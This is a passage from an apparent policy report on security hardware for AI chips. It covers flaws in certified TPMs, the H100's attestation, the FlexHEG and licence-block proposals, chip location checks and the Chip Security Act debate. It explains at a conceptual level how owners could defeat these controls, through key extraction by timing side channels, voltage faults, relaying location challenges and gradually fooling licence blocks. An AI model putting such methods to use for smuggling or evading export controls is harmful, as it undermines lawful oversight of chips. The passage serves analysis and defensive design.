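To exploit these errors, an attacker must be able to send commands to the TPM, which is difficult for a stranger but something the owner can already do. The errors also suggest that making code public is not enough to ensure its flaws are found quickly, since anyone could have read this code and the errors still stayed in it for years while manufacturers copied them into their products.

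### Why evaluators missed the flaws

Many critics blamed secrecy. Nemec and colleagues reported that Infineon supplied its library only in compiled form, without the source code, even for certification. They may have been describing the evaluation of cards built on the library, since a laboratory that evaluates the library itself at EAL5 should see the source. The cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange asked on the cr.yp.to blog (2017) whether the BSI had never made Infineon justify how it generated primes, or had accepted a faulty justification. They added that the journalist Hanno Böck had apparently asked the BSI for comment and received no answer.

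A cr.yp.to blog post argues that certifiers should favour open designs, because secrecy can delay the discovery of a flaw until far more people depend on the product. ENISA's scoring rules discourage open designs, because a vendor that publishes its design loses the points for secrecy, which makes its chip slightly harder to certify.

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because the researchers who found the flaws in TPM chips did not have the source code either. They studied the chips' keys, signatures, timing and radiation. A laboratory could have done the same with less effort by using known test keys. It could have found TPM-Fail by making thousands of signatures, sorting them by how long they took and checking whether the fast ones had zeros in common. Cryptographers had known about timing attacks for over twenty years, and Sparks had proposed trying them on TPMs in his 2007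 thesis.

Lack of time is a better excuse for missing EUCLEAK. Roche worked on it for two years and first searched another part of the signing process without success. An evaluator has about three months. ROCA falls in between, because the factoring method was new, but an evaluator who saw the formula might have asked whether 99 random bits were enough for a 256-bit prime.

It is harder to explain why some 80 evaluations all missed the same flaw. If each had had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding it, the chance that all would miss it would have been less than 2 per cent. The evaluations were probably not independent, because a laboratory that finds a familiar library in a new chip has good reason to rely on earlier results and use its limited time to examine what has changed. Reusing evidence saves money, but the number of certificates then grows much faster than the amount of scrutiny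 behind them.

Moghimi and colleagues wanted an evaluation process that keeps changing as new attacks appear. This would help with TPM-Fail and ROCA, because a laboratory can easily add a test for a published attack. It would do less for a flaw nobody has thought of yet, and vendors would have to pay for repeated testing of products they had already sold.

### Repairing certified chips

The vendors usually produced a fix within a year:

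| Flaw | Certificates of affected products | From private report to fix |
|---|---|---|
| ROCA | Up to EAL5+; FIPS 140-2 | About eight months |
| TPM-Fail, Intel | None | Nine months |
| TPM-Fail, STMicroelectronics | EAL4+; FIPS 140-2 level 2 | Four months |
| EUCLEAK | About 80 evaluations, AVA_VAN.4 or 5 | Three months |

The fix was not always simple to deliver. STMicroelectronics gave the researchers a new version of the chip, and they confirmed that it resisted their attack. For TPMs already in computers, the researchers recommended a firmware update or, where that was not feasible, a replacement. Intel told them that its firmware TPM contained an outdated version of its own cryptographic library. Researchers had already reported similar timing faults in earlier versions of that library, but the warning had not reached everyone at Intel who used the code.

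After ROCA, Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and other companies released updates. An update made new keys safe, but the owner still had to replace every key the TPM had already made, along with anything that depended on it. *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017), from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, advised replacing both vulnerable keys and vulnerable devices. Nemec and colleagues noted that for a TPM this could mean replacing the laptop, because replacing the chip alone is hardly practical.

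A corrected product needs a new Common Criteria certificate. Svenda and colleagues found that Infineon had a corrected TPM certified six months after it learned of ROCA, which they considered notably fast. The speed helped customers but left little time to look for other faults, and the flaw behind EUCLEAK was already in the library. After EUCLEAK, some BSI-certified products had to be certified again because they met the requirements only with updated software, heise online's *EUCLEAK* reported.

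Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, had moved to a different cryptographic library in May 2024, and Roche confirmed that new devices resisted his attack. Owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so those with older keys had to buy a replacement or accept the risk. Roche thought it was still safer to log in with a vulnerable YubiKey than without one. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how NCC Group took on a request in late 2024 to reproduce the attack.

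### Planning for flaws in AI chips

These flaws would matter more in an AI chip, because its owner may want to exploit them. Suppose a chip signs one reply to a location check each day. If it had the fault in Intel's older firmware, its owner could calculate the chip's identity key from nine days of replies, without opening the case, and use the key to fake the chip's location.

With the ROCA flaw, the same attack would cost about $20,000 per chip on average at 2017 prices. For 10,000 chips worth $25,000 each, the total would be $200 million, most of their value, so few smugglers would try it. Exploiting the nine-signature flaw would cost them almost nothing. Both flaws are in a few lines of code, and an authority could not have known in advance which kind it would face.

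Giving each chip its own secret helps much less against a flaw in shared code than against physical attacks. Once the flaw is public, every key generated by that code is suspect, and the export authority can't tell a genuine chip from a copy. If Nvidia and AMD both licensed the same security module, this could happen to both companies' chips on the same day. Estonia could block its citizens' cards and issue new certificates because it knew who the cardholders were and they wanted working cards. An export authority that blocked every AI chip's key would have no evidence from any of the chips until the repair was complete. If the chips also needed operating licences, honest data centres might have to stop work.

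A second identity key would help, as long as it came from different code and preferably used a different algorithm. The Infineon TPMs had something like this by accident, because their endorsement keys were unaffected. After a firmware update, a TPM could use its endorsement key to get a new attestation key certified. An AI chip maker would have to install the second key at the factory, since a chip with no trustworthy key can't prove that it is the right chip to receive one.

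The authority would also have to make sure that owners install the repair. Most TPM owners want a security update, but a smuggler would prefer to keep the old firmware. The authority could reject reports from old versions, but an owner who has the chip's key can sign a false report that the new version is running. The chip therefore also needs a new key that the old firmware could not have revealed, and it should refuse to go back to an earlier version.

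All of this requires an update channel, and whoever controls it has power over the chip's owner. A company that can replace faulty signing code can also add a licence requirement to a chip sold without one. Requiring several parties to approve each update would limit that power but slow urgent repairs. In most of these cases, the researchers kept the details private for several months while the vendor worked on a fix, but someone planning to smuggle chips would not have given the authority any notice.

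It would be sensible to settle in advance who may approve an emergency repair and how long it stays valid without the other parties' consent. Publishing each update's source code would let buyers check that a repair makes no other changes, if they can also confirm that the chip runs firmware built from that code.

Publication also helps smugglers look for flaws, and they may search harder than anyone else. Intel paid Moghimi and colleagues separate rewards for three vulnerabilities, and an authority could offer much larger rewards for a flaw in an AI chip. This would be most useful before the chips are sold, when the manufacturer still has all of them and can replace the code and keys without asking anyone's permission.

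## 2022–2026: Security hardware in AI chips, and how far it has been certified

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre AI chip announced in 2022, can already do much of what a TPM does. It has its own keys, checks its firmware when it starts and can sign a report on its condition. Nvidia built these functions for customers who rent chips from cloud companies, and several proposals for governance features would extend them. An export authority would then be relying on hardware designed for customers whose security concerns differ from its own.

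### The H100's root of trust

The H100 is a GPU, a type of processor originally designed for graphics that also suits AI. It runs its own firmware, which a TPM on the server's motherboard can't record unless other software measures it. The GPU therefore needs its own root of trust.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises how RAND, an American research institute, describes the chip. Nvidia fuses keys into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, secure boot checks that the firmware carries a valid signature. The GPU can then produce an attestation report, which protected software on the server's main processor verifies.

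The fused keys do much the same job as a TPM's endorsement key. Secure boot goes further than a TPM, because an H100 should not run firmware that lacks a valid signature, while a TPM records an altered bootloader but lets it run. Whoever holds the signing key therefore has some power over the chip after the sale. In *Part II* of a three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggested that new firmware could make existing accelerators stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorised them. An owner who expected this could decline to install the firmware, so it would have to be on the chip before delivery.

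The H100 also counts its arithmetic operations, memory accesses and the data that crosses its links. Adapting these counters would be the cheapest way to give a regulator a total for a training run. Ansari thinks it would also be the most vulnerable to cheating, because Nvidia designed the counters for debugging and anyone who controls the firmware interfaces can get at them.

### Confidential computing

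A company that rents a GPU sends its model and data to a machine that someone else controls. Nvidia's confidential computing keeps the model and data in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the machine's operating system and its operator can't read. Before sending anything, the company can check an attestation report to confirm the protection is on.

This arrangement is closer to AI governance than most uses of a TPM, because the customer checks hardware owned by the party he distrusts. An export authority would be in a similar position, but it would have to check whole data centres, and Nvidia began with one GPU at a time. The release notes for Nvidia's trusted computing software (NVIDIA, 2025) list confidential computing for single GPUs of the H100's generation and the next, Blackwell. They also list a separate mode, Protected PCIe, for eight GPUs of the H100's generation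 and the four switches that connect them.

Ansari's statement in April 2026 that current GPUs did not support confidential computing across several chips therefore needs a small qualification, though it makes only a modest practical difference. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), developers of the most advanced models typically use large numbers of chips, for example more than 100,000 H100s. In groups of eight, 100,000 chips would form 12,500 groups. Even if every group's reports were accurate, a regulator would still need a way to tell which groups had been used for the same training run.

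The larger gap is in physical security. RAND found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its confidential computing could withstand sophisticated tampering. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access can defeat attestation on processors and accelerators used for AI. The vendors replied that such attacks were outside their stated threat model, the list of attacks they design a product to resist.

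Microsoft had answered similarly when researchers read BitLocker keys from a laptop's wires. The vendors' answer is reasonable for a customer who rents GPUs from a reputable cloud company, which has little to gain from attaching probes to its own servers. It doesn't help an export authority, because the suspected smuggler has the servers in his own building. The authority also has to trust the main processor as well as the GPU, because protected software on the processor verifies the GPU's report. An owner who can break that protection may be able to pass off a false result without touching the GPU.

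### Caliptra and OpenTitan

Outsiders can't read the design of most roots of trust, but anyone may inspect and reuse the designs of Caliptra and OpenTitan. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that a company can build into a larger chip, such as a processor or an accelerator. Google and several partners had launched OpenTitan in 2019. Its first design was for a separate security chip, physically more like a discrete TPM.

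Caliptra identifies firmware using DICE, a method from the Trusted Computing Group. In DICE, the signing key depends on the firmware, whereas a TPM stores measurements in registers and signs them with a key that stays the same. The chip combines a secret set at manufacture with a measurement of the first piece of firmware, and derives a new secret and key from the result. It then repeats the process with the new secret and the next piece of firmware.

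In the toy hash from the boot sequence, suppose the chip's secret is 12 and the genuine firmware measures 17. Joining them gives 1217, and 1217² mod 97 is 93. If an attacker substitutes firmware that measures 58, the result is 1258² mod 97, which is 9. The altered firmware never receives the 93, so it can't sign reports with the genuine version's key, and its reports will look like those of a different program.

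AMD and Nvidia compete in AI chips, so their joint work on Caliptra is better evidence than their membership of the Trusted Computing Group two decades ago that rivals can agree on a root of trust for AI hardware. However, they agreed on a component that protects their customers, and it does not check location or licences.

An open design would ease some of a foreign buyer's suspicion, because the buyer could see what the hardware block is meant to do. The buyer would still need evidence that the factory had built the block to that design. Mistakes in a shared design also spread to the products that use it, as happened with the Trusted Computing Group's reference code.

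### What the certificates cover

At least one AI accelerator, Nvidia's H100, has passed FIPS 140-3 at level 2 (certificate number 5446), according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia through the process. A FIPS certificate covers a cryptographic module, and the vendor sets out the module's boundary and firmware versions in a security policy. A buyer would have to read that policy to learn which parts of the GPU the laboratory examined.

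As with TPMs, level 2 is more useful to an inspector than to an authority that relies on remote reports. FIPS 140 is about cryptography, so the certificate does not mean that a laboratory has tested a location check or a count of operations.

The certification process was slow. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot*, a copy of the official list of products in laboratory testing, gives 22 February 2024 as the H100's date. The same copy includes a product dated 17 July 2025, so the H100 was still in testing almost 17 months later. By then Nvidia had moved on to Blackwell. Certification also lags behind new TPMs, but a TPM that is one version behind still does its job, whereas a frontier developer wants the newest accelerator.

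sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* shows that another Nvidia module, the "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module", was still under review on 6 November 2026. Vera is a CPU that Nvidia sells alongside its GPUs, so a certificate for this module would not cover a GPU, though it might matter for the processor that checks the GPU's report.

Nvidia also holds a Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, which the Dutch scheme issued in February 2026. The certificate could easily mislead a buyer. According to sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*, it covers software that keeps programs separate on Nvidia's computers for cars. The plus sign refers only to a basic procedure for handling reported flaws, and the vulnerability analysis grade is AVA_VAN.3, one level below what the TPM profile requires.

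In April 2026, AMD obtained a level 1 certificate for the security processor in "Strix Halo", according to *Cryptographic Testing*, a list from the testing laboratory atsec. Strix Halo is a chip for PCs, so this certificate does not cover a data-centre accelerator either. Researchers used a voltage fault to break the security processors in earlier AMD chips. Level 1 requires only production-grade parts, so the certificate is no evidence that the newer processor would resist the same attack.

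None of the 225 products that NIST's *IUT List* showed in laboratory testing on 28 November 2026 has Nvidia, Caliptra or OpenTitan in its name. A company that builds Caliptra into its own chip may submit it under another name, and one further entry on the list is hidden, so the absence of these names is only weak evidence about what laboratories are testing.

### A security module that blocks the chip

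CNAS's January 2024 design would add the hardened security module described earlier to every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and any required licence were valid and up to date. A smuggler therefore couldn't keep using old firmware to exploit a flaw in it, because the chips would stop working without the update.

CNAS proposed introducing the features in stages. The first stage would be new firmware that ties exported chips to an operating licence, for countries where smuggling is likely. The second would be chips that show evidence of tampering, which would be enough wherever inspectors could visit. The third would be chips that resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary.

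The first stage would be the easiest to defeat. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is a well-timed voltage fault, like the one Jacob and colleagues used against AMD's firmware TPM. The security of a firmware licence therefore depends on how well the chip resists such faults.

CNAS estimated that leading chip firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Had they started at once, in January 2024, they would have finished between July 2025 and January 2028. Ansari, citing the same work, adds four years for enough chips to have the features, which moves the dates to between July 2029 and January 2032. Petrie and Aarne used a different calculation and reached a similar result, 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. They allowed one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips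 to stop being useful at the frontier. Aarne also worked on the CNAS report, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

Both start from the day the manufacturers begin serious work. The TPM's history suggests that this is the date to worry about, because its founders agreed on a specification in under two years, but most of them then waited to ship it until they had a commercial reason.

### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

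Petrie and Aarne's own design is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees). A guarantee processor checks the accelerator's activity against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator from tampering. The developer's code and data stay inside the enclosure. The guarantee processor outputs only a signed certificate that the work complied, which the developer can show to a regulator.

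The guarantee processor would have enough computing power to repeat some of the accelerator's work. A Blackwell chip has 192 main computing units, so rechecking the work of one takes about 1/192 of the chip's computing power. If the guarantee processor sampled at random, a developer who falsified 1,000 steps would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of escaping every check.

In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider more robust, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through the guarantee processor, so the processor doesn't have to rely on what the accelerator reports about itself. They suggest building the processor into the network interface controller, the part that connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. Companies other than Nvidia can make this part, so a government could begin without Nvidia's help. But these controllers handle up to 800 gigabits a second,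 and Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the checks would slow them down.

The enclosure requirements depend on what the developer is promising. If the developer only has to prove what its chips did in the past, opening the enclosure just has to leave marks. For a promise about the future, the enclosure must detect an intrusion and permanently disable the accelerator before the attacker can reach the keys or the checks. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cares about being caught could break the seal and keep using the chips.

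Some products already respond to tampering. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices from IBM and Private Machines with the highest FIPS 140 rating, level 4. Nobody had publicly broken these four, though someone had broken an older IBM model. The devices are security processors, and an enclosure for an AI accelerator would have to let out far more heat. Its sensors would usually need a battery to keep working while the chip is unplugged.

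The enclosures would also have to be very reliable. If one in a thousand raised a false alarm each year, an owner of 100,000 chips worth $25,000 each would lose 100 chips, or $2.5 million, a year. The owner might accept that loss, but would also have to persuade the regulator each time that the alarm was false.

A physically unclonable function, or PUF, would remove the need for a battery. It derives a key from tiny physical differences between objects, such as in the electrical properties of a wire mesh in the enclosure's wall. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the key is lost. Losing the key disables the accelerator only if the key protects something the accelerator can't run without, such as its firmware. But an attacker who obtained one readable copy of the firmware, perhaps from an employee of the manufacturer, could use it in all their chips, so this design has the same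 weakness as sharing one secret across 10,000 chips.

FlexHEG's rules could change after the sale, but only with the approval of parties named in advance. This would address a foreign buyer's fear that one government might quietly add rules. For buyers who distrust the hardware itself, Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and acting on any answer two of them agree on. They concede that more processors might also give a saboteur more chances to block the chip.

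Their rough guess is that a cost increase of 1 to 2 per cent would be acceptable in ordinary circumstances, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political backing. For a $25,000 accelerator, an increase of 1 to 2 per cent is $250 to $500. That would pay for much more protection than a TPM, which cost about $5 in 2003, though nobody yet knows what a suitable enclosure would cost.

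### Thousands of small licence checks

A security module or a guarantee processor gives an attacker a single target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed spreading the check across the chip instead. Thousands of tiny "security blocks" would each control a simple but necessary operation, such as sending data left or right according to its address. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control.

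Each block works independently and gets its own licence:

1. When the chip is switched on, the block sets its usage allowance to 0 and generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number that it will use only once.
2. Other circuits on the chip collect the nonces. The owner sends them to the authoriser, which could be a national regulator or a group of countries.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs the nonce with its private key. The signed result is the licence, which the owner returns to the chip.
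4. The block checks the licence with a public key that the manufacturer has wired into the circuit. If the licence is valid for the current nonce, the block increases its allowance by a set amount.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one. At 0, the block stops doing its part of the chip's work until a new licence arrives.

Petrie would use elliptic-curve signatures, but RSA with small numbers is easier to follow. Suppose the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the authoriser's private key is 7. The block generates the nonce 8. The authoriser calculates 8^7 mod 33, which is 2, and sends 2 as the licence. The block calculates 2^3 mod 33, gets 8 and accepts the licence. For the next licence, the block generates the nonce 5. If the owner resubmits the 2, the block gets 8 instead of 5 and rejects it.

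The block needs only the public numbers 3 and 33, so it contains no secret. ROCA, TPM-Fail, EUCLEAK and the attack on AMD's firmware TPM all worked by extracting a secret, so they would have nothing to extract here. A location check can't be built this way, because the chip needs a private key to prove its identity to someone else.

Kauer restarted a TPM to get an empty record that he could fill as he liked. Restarting a security block would instead erase its allowance and leave it with no permission to work. A smuggler who collected licences in Malaysia would therefore lose any allowance he had saved when he unplugged the chips to ship them to China. Stopping a clock wouldn't help him either, because the allowance counts operations, not time.

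This means honest owners must make a new request after every power cut. A network failure could also stop their work, so Petrie proposes licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Data centres kept off the internet for security might object to sending out any data. Petrie estimates that each request would contain about 10 kilobytes of nonces. Because nonces are random numbers, stolen data hidden among them would be hard to detect.

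#### Could an attacker defeat the blocks?

Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against side channels and voltage faults. Side channels matter less, because a block that only verifies signatures has no secret to leak. Protection against voltage faults is necessary, but even if it tripled the size of every block, 10,000 blocks would take up only 1.5 per cent of the chip.

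The number of blocks is less of an obstacle to voltage faults than it seems. Petrie argues that an attacker would have to fool thousands of separate circuits, but the attacker could do this gradually, because a block that has wrongly accepted a licence keeps its allowance while he works on the others. Suppose each disturbance has a one in ten chance of fooling any given block. The chance of fooling 1,000 blocks together is effectively zero, but fooling each of them at least once would take only about 70 disturbances on average. The design therefore depends heavily on the detector that Petrie also suggests putting in each block, which resets the allowance to 0 when it senses a disturbance.

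Editing the circuits would be harder. A laboratory can cut and reconnect wires on a chip with a focused ion beam, but the most common machines are too coarse for the smallest features of a modern accelerator. The attacker would also have to make thousands of precise edits on every chip. For comparison, Tarnovsky spent six months working on one Infineon chip.

A design error is more dangerous, because identical blocks would all contain it. The EUCLEAK flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library went undetected through about 80 evaluations, and copying the same circuit 10,000 times would not have protected against it. Petrie proposes putting several independently designed kinds of block on each chip, some with different cryptography and some with none.

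The last kind would hold 10,000 secret bits that the authoriser also knows, and each nonce would specify 50 of them. A hundred licences would reveal at most 5,000 bits, so after about five years of monthly licences an attacker would know roughly half of any 50 and have to guess the other 25. Trying all 2^25 (about 34 million) possibilities at one guess a second would take about a year.

The most valuable secret in the system would be the authoriser's private key. A thief who obtained it could license every chip that accepts it, and if the authoriser lost every copy, those chips would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to cooperate to sign. He also wants different keys for different batches of chips, to limit the damage from a theft. This is awkward if the public key is wired into the circuit, because each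 new key then requires changing the pattern the factory uses to print the chip.

#### What happens when a licence runs out

Petrie's blocks would make a chip without a licence useless. RAND's version, which Ansari describes, would cut the chip's performance to 1 per cent of normal. The chip could still communicate and request a new licence, but a smuggler would need a hundred such chips to match one licensed chip. RAND compares the scheme with Intel On Demand, a commercial product that switches on extra processor features when the customer pays.

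The comparison shows that a chip can check a licence and that some customers will accept this. But an Intel customer who stops paying loses only an optional extra and can still use the processor, whereas a foreign government's decision could make a licensed AI chip worthless to its holder.

### How ready the proposals are

Ansari's taxonomy sorts 20 mechanisms into four grades of readiness. A "currently deployable" mechanism exists as a production system or functional prototype. A "near-term" mechanism still needs engineering work but no fundamental research. One that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype, and a "speculative" one has no clear route to being built.

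| Feature | Rating, April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Attestation that builds on security hardware already on sale | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a government with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Approval of a training run by several parties' signatures | Speculative |

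The measures that Ansari rates as deployable today all work from outside the chip. They include cloud companies' billing records, power monitoring, inspections and export controls. Ansari rates software location checks as near-term.

The ratings come from a review of published work, not hardware tests, and several of the proposals share an author. Petrie wrote the paper on embedded off-switches and co-wrote both the FlexHEG study and O'Gara and colleagues' report. Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed, which partly offsets this. The review may be slightly too harsh on FlexHEG, because Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype. However, the prototype relies on measurements of power use and is far from being a processor that checks everything an accelerator sends.

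Ansari does not think a governance feature has to be unbreakable. For companies and criminals, breaking it should cost more than complying. A government can probably break any individual chip, but it can't easily repeat delicate laboratory work on thousands of them, so the feature only needs to ensure that an attack leaves evidence. The more serious danger from a government is a back door added during design or manufacture, which would be in every chip from the start. TPM evaluations already include a check of the vendor's development sites, and AI chips would need a stricter one.

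### The TPM and AI chips compared

| | TPM | Nvidia's confidential computing | Proposed modules, FlexHEG and licence blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who relies on the report | Mostly the owner or his employer; sometimes a games publisher | A customer who rents the GPU | An export authority, regulator or treaty body |
| Who the attacker is | A thief or malicious software; in the current profile, also a hostile user | Someone who controls the server's software | The owner, with the chip in his hands |
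| What the device can refuse to do | Release a key | Run firmware without a valid signature | Compute |
| Value at stake | One owner's data, or a game account | The customer's model and data | About $25,000 per chip, often for thousands of chips |
| Number of units | Over two billion, by the Trusted Computing Group's count | Over 100,000 H100s for a single leading developer | None in production |
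| Certificates held | 58 under Common Criteria and 27 under FIPS 140 for TPM 2.0 products, up to 2023 | FIPS 140-3 level 2 for the H100 | None |

Advanced AI chips would be easier to inspect than TPMs because there are far fewer of them. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000. An authority could keep a register of every advanced AI chip and visit the buildings that house them, which was never practical for two billion TPMs.

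The row on attackers is less encouraging, because the H100's certificate and its confidential computing both suit a customer who trusts the people in the data centre but distrusts some of the software. An export authority would need the manufacturer to design the chip from the beginning to resist a hostile owner, and then a laboratory to test that resistance. Safford admitted in 2002 that TPM chips had no particular defences against physical attack, and their makers took about six years to reach a protection profile that required such defences.

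## 2024–December 2026: Location checks, licences and the return of the dispute over control

By December 2026, the US Congress was close to requiring location checks or regular stocktaking for AI chips sold abroad. It had not required operating licences, but fear of them had shaped the debate from the beginning. Many of the arguments came from the dispute over Palladium, but this time the chip industry sided with the critics.

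### Measuring distance by time

In the usual design, a landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number to sign and times the reply. The limit of 1,500 kilometres for a 10-millisecond reply assumes that the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum, which radio links come close to. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so over fibre the same reply time puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres. A cautious authority would use the 1,500-kilometre limit.

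Suppose a buyer has declared that his chips are in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 kilometres from a landmark in Singapore. The round trip through fibre takes 3 milliseconds, and network equipment adds a little more. If he has moved the chips to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, no reply can arrive through fibre in under 26 milliseconds. A landmark that accepts only replies within 10 milliseconds will reject any reply from Shenzhen.

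Congestion can slow an honest chip's reply to 30 milliseconds, but it can't make a signal arrive early, so the landmark can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply. If one reply in ten gets through without much delay, fifty tries have a 99.5 per cent chance of including at least one such reply.

Signing also takes time, which the landmark may subtract from the measured delay. This is safe only if the owner can't speed up the chip. If the landmark subtracts 50 milliseconds but the owner has sped up the chip so that it signs in 40, the chip will appear 1,000 kilometres nearer than it is.

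A computer in Kuala Lumpur can pass a timed location check on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen only if it has a copy of the chip's key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract that key. They propose recognising each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead, and in small tests they re-identified GPUs with up to 100 per cent accuracy. But telling genuine chips apart is easier than detecting a device built to imitate one.

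Satellite positioning would be more precise, but according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake. A rough location is often enough for export control, since the authority mainly needs to know that a chip is not in China.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The two estimates can't describe the same system. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 used servers rented from Google, so the lower estimate may be realistic if landmarks don't need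 their own machines. Even $12.5 million would buy only 500 accelerators at $25,000 each.

### The first objection, to licences

Critics objected to operating licences before they objected to location checks. In March 2024 the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, published Daniel Castro's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*, a reply to the proposals from CNAS and RAND. Castro imagined an Indian company that buys 10,000 GPUs and resells them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could make the chips useless by refusing to renew their licences. But honest foreign buyers would know that the US government could disable their chips in the same way.

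Castro argued that American politicians should recognise this fear, because they had worried that China might disable connected cars on American roads or cranes in American ports. He said they would be outraged if another country put such a control into products sold in the United States. He also thought that export controls would not hold China back for long, so American chip makers would lose sales for little benefit.

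He was less troubled by RAND's other idea, "fixed set", which would let a chip communicate only with an approved group of chips or only up to a certain limit. The chips would keep working whatever the US government later decided, and a company could export small clusters or games consoles without worrying that someone would combine their chips into a supercomputer.

CNAS had anticipated part of Castro's objection by proposing licences with terms known in advance and approval by several parties. But shared approval would limit the country that wants the control. If India had a vote on renewing licences for chips in India, the Indian company would be safer, but the United States could no longer act alone to cut the company off when it suspected that chips had been diverted.

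### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every advanced AI chip before export. Exporters would have to report credible information that a chip had moved, changed hands or been tampered with. Commerce also had a year to study further features, including ways to verify a chip's workload and to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. It then had to require any features it found appropriate.

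The bill's supporters could cite plenty of smuggling cases. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, that reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion of Nvidia chips reaching China in three months.

Supporters also expected honest buyers to benefit. The Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era of "trusted trade"* argued that a check could confirm a chip's location without monitoring what its user did. According to the bill, exports to partner countries would become larger and faster once smuggling was easier to detect. But it only asked Commerce to recommend looser export rules, so Nvidia could not count on extra sales in return.

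In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan endorsed exploring location verification. The same month, industry groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider what they called "burdensome" tracking requirements, and to review feasibility and standardisation first.

In Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, the technology trade group ITI said that foreign customers already had unfounded doubts about American technology. It warned that even a hint that companies might have to tell the US government what their chips were computing would make these doubts worse. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argued that a location feature could give attackers a new way into the systems that American and allied companies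 run on the chips.

The security objection is weaker if the check uses a key that is already in the chip. James Petrie, who designed the licence blocks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation showed such a key in its processors. Petrie works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. Even with an existing key, new firmware can contain new mistakes, as the flaws in certified TPMs showed.

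### China questions Nvidia

In the summer of 2025, before Congress had voted on the tracking bill, Chinese officials questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, a chip the company had slowed down to comply with American export rules. Transformer attributed their concern partly to the bill.

Nvidia replied publicly that its chips had no back doors, kill switches or spyware and never would. The company argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a hidden control is a vulnerability whoever it is meant for, because hackers and hostile governments will look for it too. It compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake in case he decides the owner shouldn't be driving.

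Nvidia's historical example was the Clipper chip of 1993. Clipper encrypted users' communications, but officials could decrypt them with copies of the keys that the US government kept. Nvidia pointed out that researchers found basic flaws in the system, that the stored keys created a central weakness, and that people lost confidence in any product with such a back door.

The comparison with Clipper fits an operating licence fairly well, because the authority's signing key would be a similar central weakness. It fits a location check poorly, because a chip that signs a random number reveals nothing about its owner's data. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, exposed Clipper's best-known flaw in 1994, when he showed that users could keep the encryption and escape the government's access. That flaw suggests a different lesson from Nvidia's, because the owner of an AI chip may likewise want to defeat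 its governance feature.

Nvidia accepted some remote monitoring, such as "find my phone" features, because it is optional software under the user's control. It also said it supported tools that check a GPU's performance with the customer's knowledge and consent. A chip's owner can know about a location check, but can't be allowed to switch it off without consequences, because a smuggler would do so. Proposals for owner override had the same problem twenty years earlier.

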